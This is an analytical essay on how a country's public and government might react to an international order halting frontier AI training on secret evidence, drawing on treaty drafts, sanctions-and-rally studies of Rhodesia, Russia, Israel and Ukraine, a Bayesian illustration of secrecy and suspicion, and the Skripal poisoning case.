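# Nationalist Backlash Against AI Training Halts Based on Undisclosed Evidence

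## What it means to halt AI training on evidence a state cannot see

A training halt is an order from outside a state that its AI developers stop some or all of their frontier training, meaning the computing runs that produce the most capable new AI models. The imposer, which issues the order, could be a powerful state, a coalition or an international body. The halted state is the one whose developers must stop. Some halts would rest on undisclosed evidence, which the imposer withholds because revealing it would expose an intelligence source or spread a dangerous capability. Nobody has yet imposed a training halt, so anyone forecasting a country's reaction has to reason from similar cases such as sanctions and arms control. That reasoning goes wrong if the forecaster doesn't specify both who has seen the evidence and which reaction they are forecasting.

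### What a halt would stop

To train a model, a developer runs data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers while an algorithm nudges those numbers towards better outputs. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write that most proposals regulate this number partly because more computation tends to bring more capability, and with it more risk. They add that the computation happens on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and outsiders can find and count those chips. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The international proposals the paper reviews mostly set lower limits, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

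*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, is the fullest draft of a halt so far. It contains a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty targets superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

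A fixed ceiling like this is public, and any developer can work out whether a planned run would break it. The draft also gives the treaty's technical body discretion to order a pause on "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until that body thinks it is safe to continue. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar power for a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must ensure that its development stops.

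A halt could follow the discovery of a forbidden training run, or a judgement that a permitted run is producing something dangerous. The judgement is much easier to dispute. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score, and the British AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Evaluations also struggle to show that a system is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Competent people could therefore see all the evidence on a model and still disagree about whether to halt its training.

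### Where things stand in December 2026

No regime for halting AI training is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they outline a path towards it that begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine technical controls on chips, tracking and legal authority to block training runs above an agreed size. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can audit.

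Political progress has lagged behind the drafting of proposals. In September, Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither measure gives anyone the power to stop a training run. On 19 November President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

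How a state leaves a halt has had less attention than how it enters one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with set criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is roughly four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

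Scher and colleagues make leaving far harder. They require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it remains open to sabotage or even military attack if it works towards superintelligence. A government that believed a secret finding was false could realistically leave under Finke's terms, but would find it very hard under theirs. Finke also expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty, and assumes that great powers would keep their word mainly to protect their reputations. Both assumptions are plausible, but Finke does not test them.

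### Why an imposer would keep the evidence back

The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors but no intelligence service of its own. It would depend on whistleblowers inside laboratories and on what member states choose to pass on from satellites, intercepted communications and informants. States share such material reluctantly, because the content of a report often reveals its source. If a report describes a meeting that only five people attended, the host government has five suspects. Intelligence services therefore commonly share material under originator control, which bars the recipient from passing it on without the supplying service's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that their technical body might adopt such practices.

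The other reason to withhold evidence is that publishing it could be dangerous. Suppose the finding is that a new training method gives a model of modest size the ability to design a pathogen. Publishing the proof would reveal the method, or at least that one exists and roughly where to look for it. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 addressed a similar problem by making information about the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, whether or not that person worked for the government. Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. Their treaty would forbid anyone to publish or teach prohibited research, and each country would need secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

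Each of these reasons justifies withholding the evidence from different people. The fear of spreading a dangerous capability is a good reason not to tell the public or a rival laboratory, but a weak reason not to tell the laboratory whose model already has it. Protecting a source requires withholding the evidence above all from those the source is spying on, who may well be the halted state's government.

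### Three degrees of secrecy

In the mildest case, the evidence is hidden only from the public. Ministers in the halted state and the heads of the laboratory concerned have read it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would probably produce this kind of secrecy most of the time. Tests for the most serious risks require access to a model's inner workings. The proposal cites researchers who would leave these tests to public auditors with security clearances, and a safety institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. In that case, the halted state's own institute would have made the finding, or at least checked it.

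The imposer might also keep the evidence from the developers while letting their government read it, so that the laboratory has only the order. Its engineers can retest their model and may reach a different conclusion, but they cannot answer a complaint that nobody has described to them. They can still argue with officials in their own government who know what the complaint is.

A halt differs in kind when the evidence is hidden even from the halted state's government, because nobody inside the country can vouch for the finding. In milder cases, an official who answers to that country's voters or ruling party has seen the evidence and can stake a career on it. Here only foreigners can vouch for it, and in the worst case they work for a rival. The halted state also cannot check the finding for mistakes. It cannot offer a narrower remedy, such as scrapping one dataset or stopping one run, because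 it does not know what the problem is. Nor can it tell what would end the halt, since the halt lasts until the imposer is satisfied and the imposer will not give its reasons.

A government that has not seen the evidence may still know whether the accusation is true, for example if the finding concerns a secret project run by its own defence ministry. It can then deny everything, because whoever imposed the halt cannot answer without exposing the source. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the government was lying or honestly confused.

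Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, how likely this last degree of secrecy is depends on which state is halted. The United States and China would make up the treaty's first Executive Council. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and the body would have to give both of them everything it holds, unfiltered, though an intelligence service could still report only its conclusion and keep the raw material at home. Other members would get what the council chose to share. A member that suspects another of a violation must notify it, and the suspect then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, but the draft does not oblige the accuser to show its evidence. Oddly, a state that sabotages or bombs a data centre must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting, but a pause order requires no such statement. The countries most exposed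 to an order they cannot examine are therefore those with serious AI laboratories and no seat on the council.

### State A and State B

In an invented example, State B has frontier laboratories and has signed a treaty that allows an international body to halt training. State A, B's main rival in AI, has also signed. A's intelligence service obtains internal test results from one of B's laboratories which suggest that a model still in training has a dangerous ability. A gives the results to the treaty body on condition that the body doesn't share them. The body's experts study the results and agree with A, and the body orders B's laboratories to stop. B's government receives the order and a short statement of the conclusion, but B's government, laboratories and public are not allowed to see the evidence. The example leaves open whether A is right, because people in B would have to react without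 knowing.

In one version of the example, only B's laboratories must stop, while in the other, every laboratory in every member state must stop, including A's. Scher and colleagues' wording would allow both, because an order can cover a single training run or a whole class of runs.

If only B stops, A gains from the order as well as having supplied the secret evidence for it, and people in B will notice. A selfish motive is harder to believe when every state stops, because A gives something up too, but it is still possible, since a freeze might favor whoever is ahead when it begins. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a country seven months behind could see a general halt as a way of keeping it there. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement, presumably because countries that are behind can catch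 up with a leader that has stopped. People in B could therefore argue either way about who gains from a general halt.

### Four outcomes that "backlash" runs together

If B's public reacted angrily, most observers would call it a backlash. The word covers at least four different things.

People in B might think better of their own government because outsiders are putting pressure on the country. Political scientists call this a rally effect, and it would show up in approval ratings taken before and after the order. People might also think worse of A or of the treaty body. Measuring this hostility to the imposer takes a separate survey question, because a person can resent a foreign power without thinking better of their own government. The third outcome is public opposition to complying, measured as the share of people who want B to refuse the order. The fourth is covert continuation, in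 which the state secretly continues forbidden training or allows others to do so. Opinion polls can't detect covert training, so finding it requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Any of these can happen without the others. Citizens of B could become hostile to A but blame their own government for signing the treaty, and so not rally behind it. They could rally behind a president who obeys the order and presents obedience as the responsible course, so that support for the government and for compliance rise together. Or they could demand that B refuse, then punish the government for complying. In that last case, a forecaster who looked only at the approval rating would see it fall and might conclude that the halt had provoked no nationalist reaction.

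Whether a state secretly continues training depends little on public opinion. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one of two main threats to their agreement, and they think a small effort on an alternative approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. B could run such a project even if its citizens were calm or had never heard of the order. It could also leave its chips idle despite furious crowds, because it feared the consequences of being caught or because its own scientists had privately come to share the worry.

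The public might also welcome the halt. Finke considers public support for limits on AI development plausible in the United States and Britain, where surveys exist, but data for most other countries are sparse. Even solid support for limits in general would not show how people feel about limits that a foreign body imposes based on a rival's secret evidence. The four outcomes may well affect one another. For example, hostility to A could make it harder for B's government to comply. Whether they do, and how strongly, has to be learned from cases, and anyone who forecasts a single probability of "backlash" is assuming the answer in advance.

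## Testing whether outside pressure makes a public rally to its government

Economic sanctions are the best-studied way of putting pressure on a country without attacking it. The idea that they can backfire inside the target country owes a lot to Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In November 1965 Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule, and dozens of countries responded with sanctions. Two months later, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung interviewed Rhodesians, most of them businessmen. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), he criticized what he called the naive theory of how sanctions work.

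One theory holds that sanctions make people poorer, people blame their leaders, and the leaders give in or lose power. Galtung thought hardship could just as well unite a society at first and divide it only much later, if ever. Shops in Salisbury, the capital of Rhodesia, displayed posters of determined-looking Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts. Newspapers ran a photograph of the prime minister, Ian Smith, on a bicycle. When a cyclone struck Mozambique in January 1966, Smith publicly offered help, suggesting that Rhodesia had plenty to spare.

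Galtung expected this unity only under three conditions. People have to see the pressure as an attack on all of them, not just on one faction. They must have little sympathy for whoever applies it, and ideally dislike them already. They also have to believe in what their country is doing so much that no alternative looks better.

Rhodesia was a poor test of the idea, though. Sanctions had barely begun to have an effect, and by one set of estimates Galtung cites, South Africa and the Portuguese territories were not enforcing them at all. He had talked mostly to businessmen, in a country whose black majority had almost no say in its government. He also saw that an opposition without an adequate way to express itself might be in the majority without knowing it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can mislead anyone who judges a country's mood from posters and conversations.

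Galtung saw the same effect in Serbia in the 1990s. In *Economic sanctions* (2006, first written in 1993), he argues that the UN Security Council's sanctions united a population that Slobodan Milošević's regime might not have united itself. The democratic opposition agreed with the regime that the sanctions were unjust and rested on the mistaken belief that Belgrade was behind everything Serbs did. But an opposition politician can share the government's view of sanctions and still want the government gone. Galtung also relied again on observation and conversation.

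A later comparison of many cases supports Galtung's conditions better than either visit does. In a 2013 working paper, Grauvogel and von Soest compared 120 episodes of sanctions to find which combinations of circumstances tended to produce particular outcomes. Sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule when the regime succeeded in using them to justify staying in power. This happened most often when the sanctions hit the entire population, the regime already had a strong claim to legitimacy, and the country had few ties to the sanctioning side. Those circumstances closely match Galtung's. However, this is still indirect evidence about public opinion, because a regime can get stronger without winning anyone over, for example by jailing its critics.

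### Reminding Russians about sanctions

Pro-Russian gunmen seized key buildings in Crimea, then part of Ukraine, on 28 February 2014. The United States imposed sanctions on 6 March, and Russia annexed Crimea later that month. Approval of the Russian leadership rose sharply. Many commentators attributed the rise to the sanctions, but the sanctions and the annexation came too close together for the timing to show which caused it.

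Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to separate them with priming experiments, which are surveys that remind a random part of the sample of some fact before asking a question. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large enough gap between their answers must come from the reminder. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) reports two nationally representative surveys, of 2,000 people in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017. Respondents rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average ratings were as follows.

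| What respondents heard first | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The US has imposed sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The EU has imposed sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| The US has imposed sanctions over Crimea | – | 3.95 |

Simply reminding people of the sanctions had no detectable effect. The two results for American sanctions were in opposite directions and cancel out. But neither survey could have ruled out a small rally effect. Frye gives a p-value of 0.24 for the January rise, so a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the reminder did nothing. That figure implies that the true effect in January could have been anywhere from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.3.

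Mentioning Crimea did raise support, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with the group that heard nothing. That is 9 percent of the scale's range. Frye's brief mistakenly calls it a gain of "36 percentage points", which would mean that more than a third of the country had changed sides.

Frye concludes that Russians were rallying around the annexation and that the sanctions contributed little. That is probably right, but he doesn't report a group that heard about Crimea without hearing about sanctions. Some of the gain may have come from annoyance that foreigners were punishing Russia for something Russians were proud of.

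*Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia* (Frye 2019), published after the full study, breaks down the average results by group. People who were already sceptical of President Putin, or who had had a difficult year financially, supported the government less when they heard about the sanctions. A reminder of Russia's poor economic performance since 2014 cut support sharply in most groups, including among Putin's supporters. The Kremlin evidently hadn't convinced everyone that sanctions were to blame for the economy's troubles, despite having spent more than two years making that case with state media at its disposal.

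The surveys found much clearer evidence of hostility to the country imposing the sanctions. In November, average support for the United States fell from 2.10 to 1.92 when people heard about American sanctions. Frye's *Are sanctions pushing Russians to 'rally around the flag'?* (Good Authority, 2017) reports a similar fall of 0.20 in the January survey. Putin's supporters accounted for the drop, while sceptics did not change their view of the United States. Sanctions therefore made some Russians like the United States less without making them like their own government more.

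The experiments can't show how Russians reacted when sanctions were first announced, which is a serious limit for forecasting. By late 2016 Russians had lived with sanctions for more than two years. The experiments compared people who were reminded of the sanctions with people who weren't. If the 2014 announcement had raised support, it would still have been higher in both groups, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Frye's result shows only that reminding people of old sanctions does not rally them.

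Alexseev and Hale (2020), in *Crimea come what may*, came closer to that moment, combining an experiment with survey data from before and after the 2014 sanctions began. They distinguish two ways in which sanctions can backfire. A government can blame foreigners for hardship that people would otherwise blame on it, or people can rally because of the attack itself, whether or not it harms them. They found no broad backfire of either kind. Sanctions reduced Putin's support, but by far less than Crimea had raised it. But being well off, which had predicted opposition to the regime before the sanctions, predicted support for it afterwards. They call this a "backlash of the better-off" and link it to "smart" sanctions, which target a leader's wealthy associates and try to spare everyone else.

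### Counting votes instead

Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2023), in *Sanctions’ Impact on Elections*, used Russian election results and reached a different conclusion. They used a model of international trade to estimate how much each of 75 Russian regions would have exported without sanctions, and used the shortfall in actual exports to measure how hard sanctions had hit each region. They then compared the last elections before the sanctions with the first ones after, held in 2016 and 2018, in about 2,300 districts within those regions.

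Putin and his party gained more where sanctions had hurt more. The regime's vote share rose by 1.4 percentage points for every extra 2.9 percent of exports (one standard deviation) that a region lost. The regime gained about 6.3 points overall in the same period. Most of the extra votes came from the Communists, who campaign more on the lost greatness of the Soviet Union than on Marxism. The liberal opposition neither gained nor lost. The paper's abstract gives a much bigger figure, a 13 percent rise in the regime's vote in the average district. The 1.4 points are the better figure for forecasting because they come straight from the regressions.

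Russian election results don't reliably show what voters want. Gold and colleagues found suspicious clusters of results at round numbers such as 50 and 75 percent. These clusters did not become more common in the regions that sanctions hit hardest, so fraud of that kind probably doesn't explain the result, though the check would miss more careful falsification. The result is also more credible because exposure to the 2014 sanctions does not predict how districts' votes changed between earlier elections.

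Frye found no general rally, and neither did Alexseev and Hale, but Gold and colleagues found one, partly because the studies measured different things. A Communist voter who already approved of Putin could switch to him on election day without changing their answer to Frye's survey. Frye also looked at hard-hit individuals, while Gold and colleagues studied hard-hit regions. A region can lose exports while most of its residents keep their jobs, and those residents may rally while the people who lost work turn against the government. That would fit the backlash of the better-off, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

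A comparison between regions also misses any effect that is the same in all of them. If sanctions had raised or lowered Putin's vote by five points in every district, Gold and colleagues would have found no effect. Their 1.4-point estimate is the effect of losing more trade than other regions, but a patriotic reaction to news of the sanctions need not depend on trade. The most likely reading of the Russian evidence is that sanctions won Putin some nationalist voters and slightly reduced his support elsewhere, and that both effects were small compared with the effect of annexing Crimea.

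### A symbolic measure in Israel and a gas dispute in Ukraine

In November 2015 the European Union told its member states to enforce the labelling of goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The rule covered food and cosmetics but not industrial goods. Eran, Feldman and Yashiv (2015), in *The EU Decision to Indicate the Origin of Products from the Settlements*, expected it to have a negligible effect on the Israeli economy as a whole. Their main worry was that it might scare companies away or lead to tougher measures.

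Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision still increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. They then ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if a country they saw as a key strategic ally imposed a complete boycott, which Grossman and colleagues consider very unlikely.

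Support for hardline policies is not the same as support for the government, so this result does not necessarily contradict Frye, who found no rally over sanctions that cost Russia far more than the labels cost Israel. The Israeli study is better evidence about opposition to complying. The two studies agree about hostility to the imposer. Timing may also matter, since Grossman and colleagues examined the effects of a new decision, while Frye reminded people of old ones.

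Russians were also unwilling to give way. In a December 2017 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, most Russians were fairly unconcerned about sanctions and opposed making concessions, such as returning Crimea, to get them lifted (*American and Russian Opinion at a Standoff on Crimea Sanctions*). Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Few Russians Are Anxious About Western Sanctions* that most were still unconcerned after the much heavier sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. People who felt some economic hardship were more likely to favour peace negotiations. This partly supports the theory Galtung called naive, although people who already wanted peace may have been readier to say that sanctions were hurting them.

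*Sanctions and Public Opinion* (Seitz and Zazzaro, 2019) studies a dispute in which Russia cut gas exports to Ukraine and prices rose sharply. It uses data on individuals' political and economic views from before and after the dispute. The price rise hit people much harder if their homes were connected to a centralised gas or heating system. Those people were more likely to shift their views towards the Western-style political and economic systems that the Ukrainian government favoured.

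Seitz and Zazzaro read this as a rally effect, and it may be one. But someone whose heating bill has just jumped because of Russia has a good reason to turn toward the West, whatever they think of the government in Kyiv. The finding fits hostility to the country applying the pressure about as well as it fits a rally. A question about approval of the government would have helped to distinguish the two.

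### How long a rally lasts

Nobody has measured how long a rally caused by sanctions alone lasts, mainly because researchers have struggled to show that such rallies happen. Rallies around Russian military action are much better documented. Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2024), in *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?*, used polls by Levada and the American company Gallup. In the Gallup data, support for Putin rose by 24 percentage points with the 2008 war in Georgia, 29 with the annexation of Crimea, and 25 between 2021 and 2022. In Levada's monthly polls, it jumped 13 points immediately after the 2022 invasion.

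Putin's approval stayed high for more than four years after Crimea, as Frye notes, and the 2022 rise held through the first year of the war. Elinder and colleagues also found larger rallies in regions where Putin had been less popular, presumably because he had more people to win over there.

Anger at the government faded faster. After Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in September 2022, Russians became less supportive of him and gloomier about the future, but Levada's figures recovered within one to five months. A mercenary group's march towards Moscow the following June had no measurable effect on opinion. A forecast of public opinion therefore needs a date, because a poll in the second week of a crisis could differ from one six months later.

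Russia's long rallies are a poor guide to how long a rally against a foreign order would last, because they followed popular government actions, and censorship and state propaganda probably helped sustain them. The votes Gold and colleagues studied suggest that sanctions can have some effect two to four years later, but the researchers make no claim about the long run.

Hostility to the country imposing sanctions may be easier to undo. In Frye's January survey, one group heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions. That group rated the United States 0.31 points higher than people who heard nothing. Frye takes this as a sign that Russians would forgive quickly if sanctions eased. But the prompt also mentioned Trump, who was about to take office, and some Russians may have liked him better than his predecessor.

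### What people hide from pollsters

People under an authoritarian government may be afraid to criticise it to an interviewer. Researchers try to get around this with list experiments. Each respondent sees a list of statements and says how many are true, but not which ones. A random half of the sample gets the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the president". If people with the short list count 2.1 true statements on average and people with the long list count 2.7, about 60 percent support the president, and no respondent has had to say whether they do.

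Elinder and colleagues cite two such studies in Russia and say the extent of the problem is debated. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) asked about the war in Ukraine and found less support than a direct question suggested, though still a majority. Frye and three co-authors (2023) asked about Putin. Their later experiments also showed less support than direct questions did, but they warned against taking this result literally, because a longer list can lower people's counts for reasons unrelated to fear.

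Some studies are more vulnerable than others to people hiding their opinions. If fear raises everyone's rating of Putin by the same amount, the difference between Frye's groups doesn't change, because random assignment made the groups equally fearful. The reminder might also make people more guarded, since mentioning a foreign adversary makes the patriotic answer feel safer. That would create the appearance of a rally, but Frye didn't find one when he mentioned sanctions alone, so that result looks fairly robust. The jump after the mention of Crimea is more open to doubt, because guarded answers could have contributed to it.

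Fear is more likely to distort comparisons over time, because a government can become more frightening between one poll and the next, as Russia's did after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Elinder and colleagues checked answers to less sensitive questions and found that Russians had also become more optimistic about the future and less keen to move abroad. The share answering "don't know" hardly changed. These results would be hard to explain if fear were behind most of the rise in reported support for Putin.

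### What carries over to a training halt

Sanctions usually work by making a country poorer, but a training halt would not make most people noticeably poorer. In *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, von Soest (2023) lists trade embargoes and most restrictions on whole sectors as costly, but not blacklists of individuals or diplomatic measures. In the invented example of State A and State B, the average citizen of B would see little economic cost from a halt, because a few laboratories would stop their largest training runs while the models people already use would presumably keep working.

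The studies of the Russian votes and the Ukrainian gas dispute are therefore weak guides to how a public would react to a halt, since both depend on some people losing more money than others. B's government would also find it difficult to scapegoat A, because there would be little hardship to blame on it. This would change if the halt lowered share prices or destroyed enough jobs for ordinary savers to feel it. The better-off would probably feel it first, and in Russia smart sanctions pushed the better-off towards the regime.

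A halt would hurt national prestige more than household budgets, so the Israeli labels are the closest match among these cases. They show that a public can react angrily to a measure that costs it almost nothing. However, the labels touched a territorial conflict that Israelis had argued about for decades, and few publics feel that strongly about who trains the largest AI model. Under Galtung's conditions, people in B would have to see an order to a few companies as an attack on everyone. That is more likely if those companies are already a source of national pride, which a forecaster could check. Frye suspected that Russians didn't rally partly because the sanctions were so narrowly targeted.

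The Crimea result suggests that a public's reaction may depend on how popular the forbidden activity was before anyone objected to it. The annexation was popular among Russians, and reminding them of it raised support for the government even when the reminder also mentioned sanctions. An order to stop B's AI programme could likewise raise support for its government if most people there are proud of the programme, but it might come as a relief if they were already nervous about it. Pollsters could measure these attitudes in advance, and doing so would probably improve a forecast more than another study of sanctions on Russia.

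A halt also has a different rationale from sanctions, which punish a country for harming others or try to make it stop. Whoever imposed a halt would claim that the training endangers everyone, including the people of B. None of the sanctions studies tested such a claim, and its effect would depend heavily on whether people in B believed it.

Who imposes the halt should matter as well. Israelis were more willing to make concessions to a close ally than to anyone else, and A is B's main rival. An order from an international body that B had joined might provoke less backlash. In a 2026 reassessment of Galtung's article, Schneider compared sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and concluded that recent research supports Galtung's view that coercion by multilateral organisations works better than coercion by a single state. But this conclusion is about whether governments give in, so it doesn't show that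 their citizens resent multilateral pressure any less.

Most of the evidence also comes from authoritarian countries. About three quarters of the countries under UN, American or EU sanctions are authoritarian, according to von Soest, and their governments have more control over what people hear about the sanctions. Israel and Ukraine are the only exceptions among the opinion studies here. There is very little evidence for forecasting the reaction in a democracy with competing parties and a free press.

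The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these cases involved a government carrying out a foreign order against its own companies. Sanctions do damage whether or not the target cooperates, but a halt works only if B's government orders its own laboratories to stop or lets someone else stop them. Putin could present himself as defying the West, and Smith could show defiance by riding his bicycle. A president of B who had just shut down the country's best laboratories at a rival's request would find it much harder to appear defiant.

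## Judging what secrecy adds to the reaction

Rhodesians, Russians and Israelis knew what other countries were objecting to. They could dispute whether a declaration of independence, an annexation or an export label justified the pressure, but nobody asked them to take the underlying facts on trust. Because the grounds for these restrictions were public, the sanctions studies don't measure how people react when the grounds are secret.

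To isolate the effect of secrecy, a forecaster has to compare two reactions to the same halt. Suppose 60 percent of people in State B would want to refuse the order if State A published its evidence, and 70 percent would if A kept it secret. Secrecy then adds 10 points, and the other 60 come from the order itself. Someone who blamed secrecy for all 70 would wrongly expect publication to calm the country. Only one of the two reactions ever happens, so the forecaster has to estimate the other.

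### From secrecy to suspicion

Most people in B could not judge a technical finding about an AI model even if they read it. They would find it easier to form a view of A's motives. A might sincerely believe that the training is dangerous, or it might be using the danger as a pretext for something else, such as holding back a competitor. People in B would start with some opinion about which is true, based mostly on what they already thought of A.

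A's announcement that it has evidence but can't show it could then affect that opinion in two ways. Secrecy hints that the halt is a pretext, because a country with no real evidence has more reason to hide the file than an honest one does. Secrecy also removes whatever could have changed a doubter's mind, since B's journalists can't look for mistakes and a respected scientist in B can't read the file and admit to being worried. The hint is fairly weak, because honest countries also have secrets to protect, and losing the chance to persuade people is usually the bigger problem.

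Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new information, shows how much secrecy should raise suspicion that a halt is a pretext. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often those who impose halts withhold their evidence. Suppose those acting sincerely withhold it 70 percent of the time and those using a pretext withhold it 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent of cases, those using a pretext publish forged or misleading evidence.

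In a hypothetical set of 200 halts, 100 are sincere and 100 are pretextual. The imposer keeps its evidence secret in 70 of the sincere cases and 95 of the pretextual ones, so about 42 percent of the secret cases are sincere. It publishes in the other 30 sincere cases and 5 pretextual ones, so about 86 percent of the published cases are sincere. Someone in B who began with a 50 percent belief that A's halt was sincere should therefore move to about 42 percent if A keeps its evidence secret and about 86 percent if A publishes it. People who start out hostile or friendly to A would get different results from the same arithmetic.

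| Belief beforehand that the halt is sincere | Belief if A keeps the evidence secret | Belief if A publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 42% | 86% |
| 90% | 87% | 98% |

Secrecy lowers confidence in A's sincerity most among the undecided. It leaves them about 43 points less confident than publication would, compared with 32 points for the hostile person and 11 for the friendly one. Publication makes the hostile person four times as confident in A's sincerity, but they still think the halt is more likely a pretext than not.

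A forecaster would probably benefit most from knowing the share of people whose verdict depends on whether A publishes its evidence. With these figures, anyone who initially puts the chance that the halt is sincere between about 14 and 58 percent would conclude that it was probably sincere if A published, and probably a pretext if A did not. Whether or not A published, people below that range would distrust it and people above it would trust it. If few people in B fall inside the range, secrecy can't change many people's views of A's motives.

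The calculation is based only on the signal that publication sends, not on what the evidence contains. Strong evidence would persuade more people than these figures suggest, and weak evidence could persuade fewer. The calculation also measures only belief, and people who believe an accusation may still resent whoever made it.

### The Salisbury poisoning

Sergei Skripal was a Russian military intelligence officer who had sold secrets to Britain and later settled there. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible.

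*PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident* (May, 2018) gave four grounds for attributing the poisoning to Russia: government scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, Russia had made such agents and still could, it had a record of assassinations, and it regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. The statement contained no laboratory data or intelligence reports.

Russia's foreign ministry began mocking it that same evening. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) describes tweets, including one with a video of snow in Britain, that accused the British of blaming Russia for everything, even the weather. The BBC's *How Putin's Russia turned humour into a weapon* reports that Russian officials and media figures later turned "highly likely" into a catchphrase for accusations against Russia based on the flimsiest evidence. Analysts use such phrases to be honest about uncertainty,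 and a public statement of the grounds for a halt would probably contain one too.

Britain's allies reacted very differently. On 22 March the British ambassador in Moscow briefed foreign diplomats with slides that Euronews' *These are the presentation slides that convinced European countries* (2018) describes in detail. They contained a timeline, some facts about Novichok, a list of earlier Russian misdeeds and the claim that there was "no plausible alternative explanation". Four days later Italy, Spain, Germany, Poland and other countries expelled Russian diplomats. In all, 28 countries and NATO expelled more than 150 Russians whom Britain described as intelligence officers.

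The slides contained little that a newspaper reader didn't already know, so they can't have done much to persuade the allies. The allies presumably trusted Britain already, or had seen intelligence in private. They resemble the friendly person in the table, who puts the probability of A at 87 percent without seeing any evidence.

Russia's foreign ministry published the slides itself, and its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, mocked governments for reaching a verdict "on the basis of six pictures". The Kremlin's spokesman complained that London had given Russia no information, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Iran has made a similar complaint about documents that nuclear inspectors relied on but would not hand over.

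On 12 April the international chemical weapons watchdog confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The next day Britain's national security adviser published a letter to NATO that disclosed more of the intelligence, including signs that Russian services had been interested in the Skripals since at least 2013, according to DW's *UK* (2018).

The biggest release came on 5 September, when prosecutors charged two Russians travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. May's statement that day gave their flight numbers and hour-by-hour movements, and Pierce (2018) passed it to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 5 September 2018 from the Permanent Representative*. Police released camera footage of the men near the Skripals' house and reported traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. May also said both men belonged to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. She kept the evidence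 for that from the public but promised to brief opposition leaders and give further detail to Parliament's intelligence committee.

On state television, Zakharova called the published evidence "God-level trolling". She suggested that airport images showed the two men in the same place at the same moment. Meduza's *Spokeswoman for Russia's Foreign Ministry went on national TV* (2018) called this theory easily refuted. Russian officials, who had mocked Britain in March for showing too little evidence, found fault in September with the evidence it had shown.

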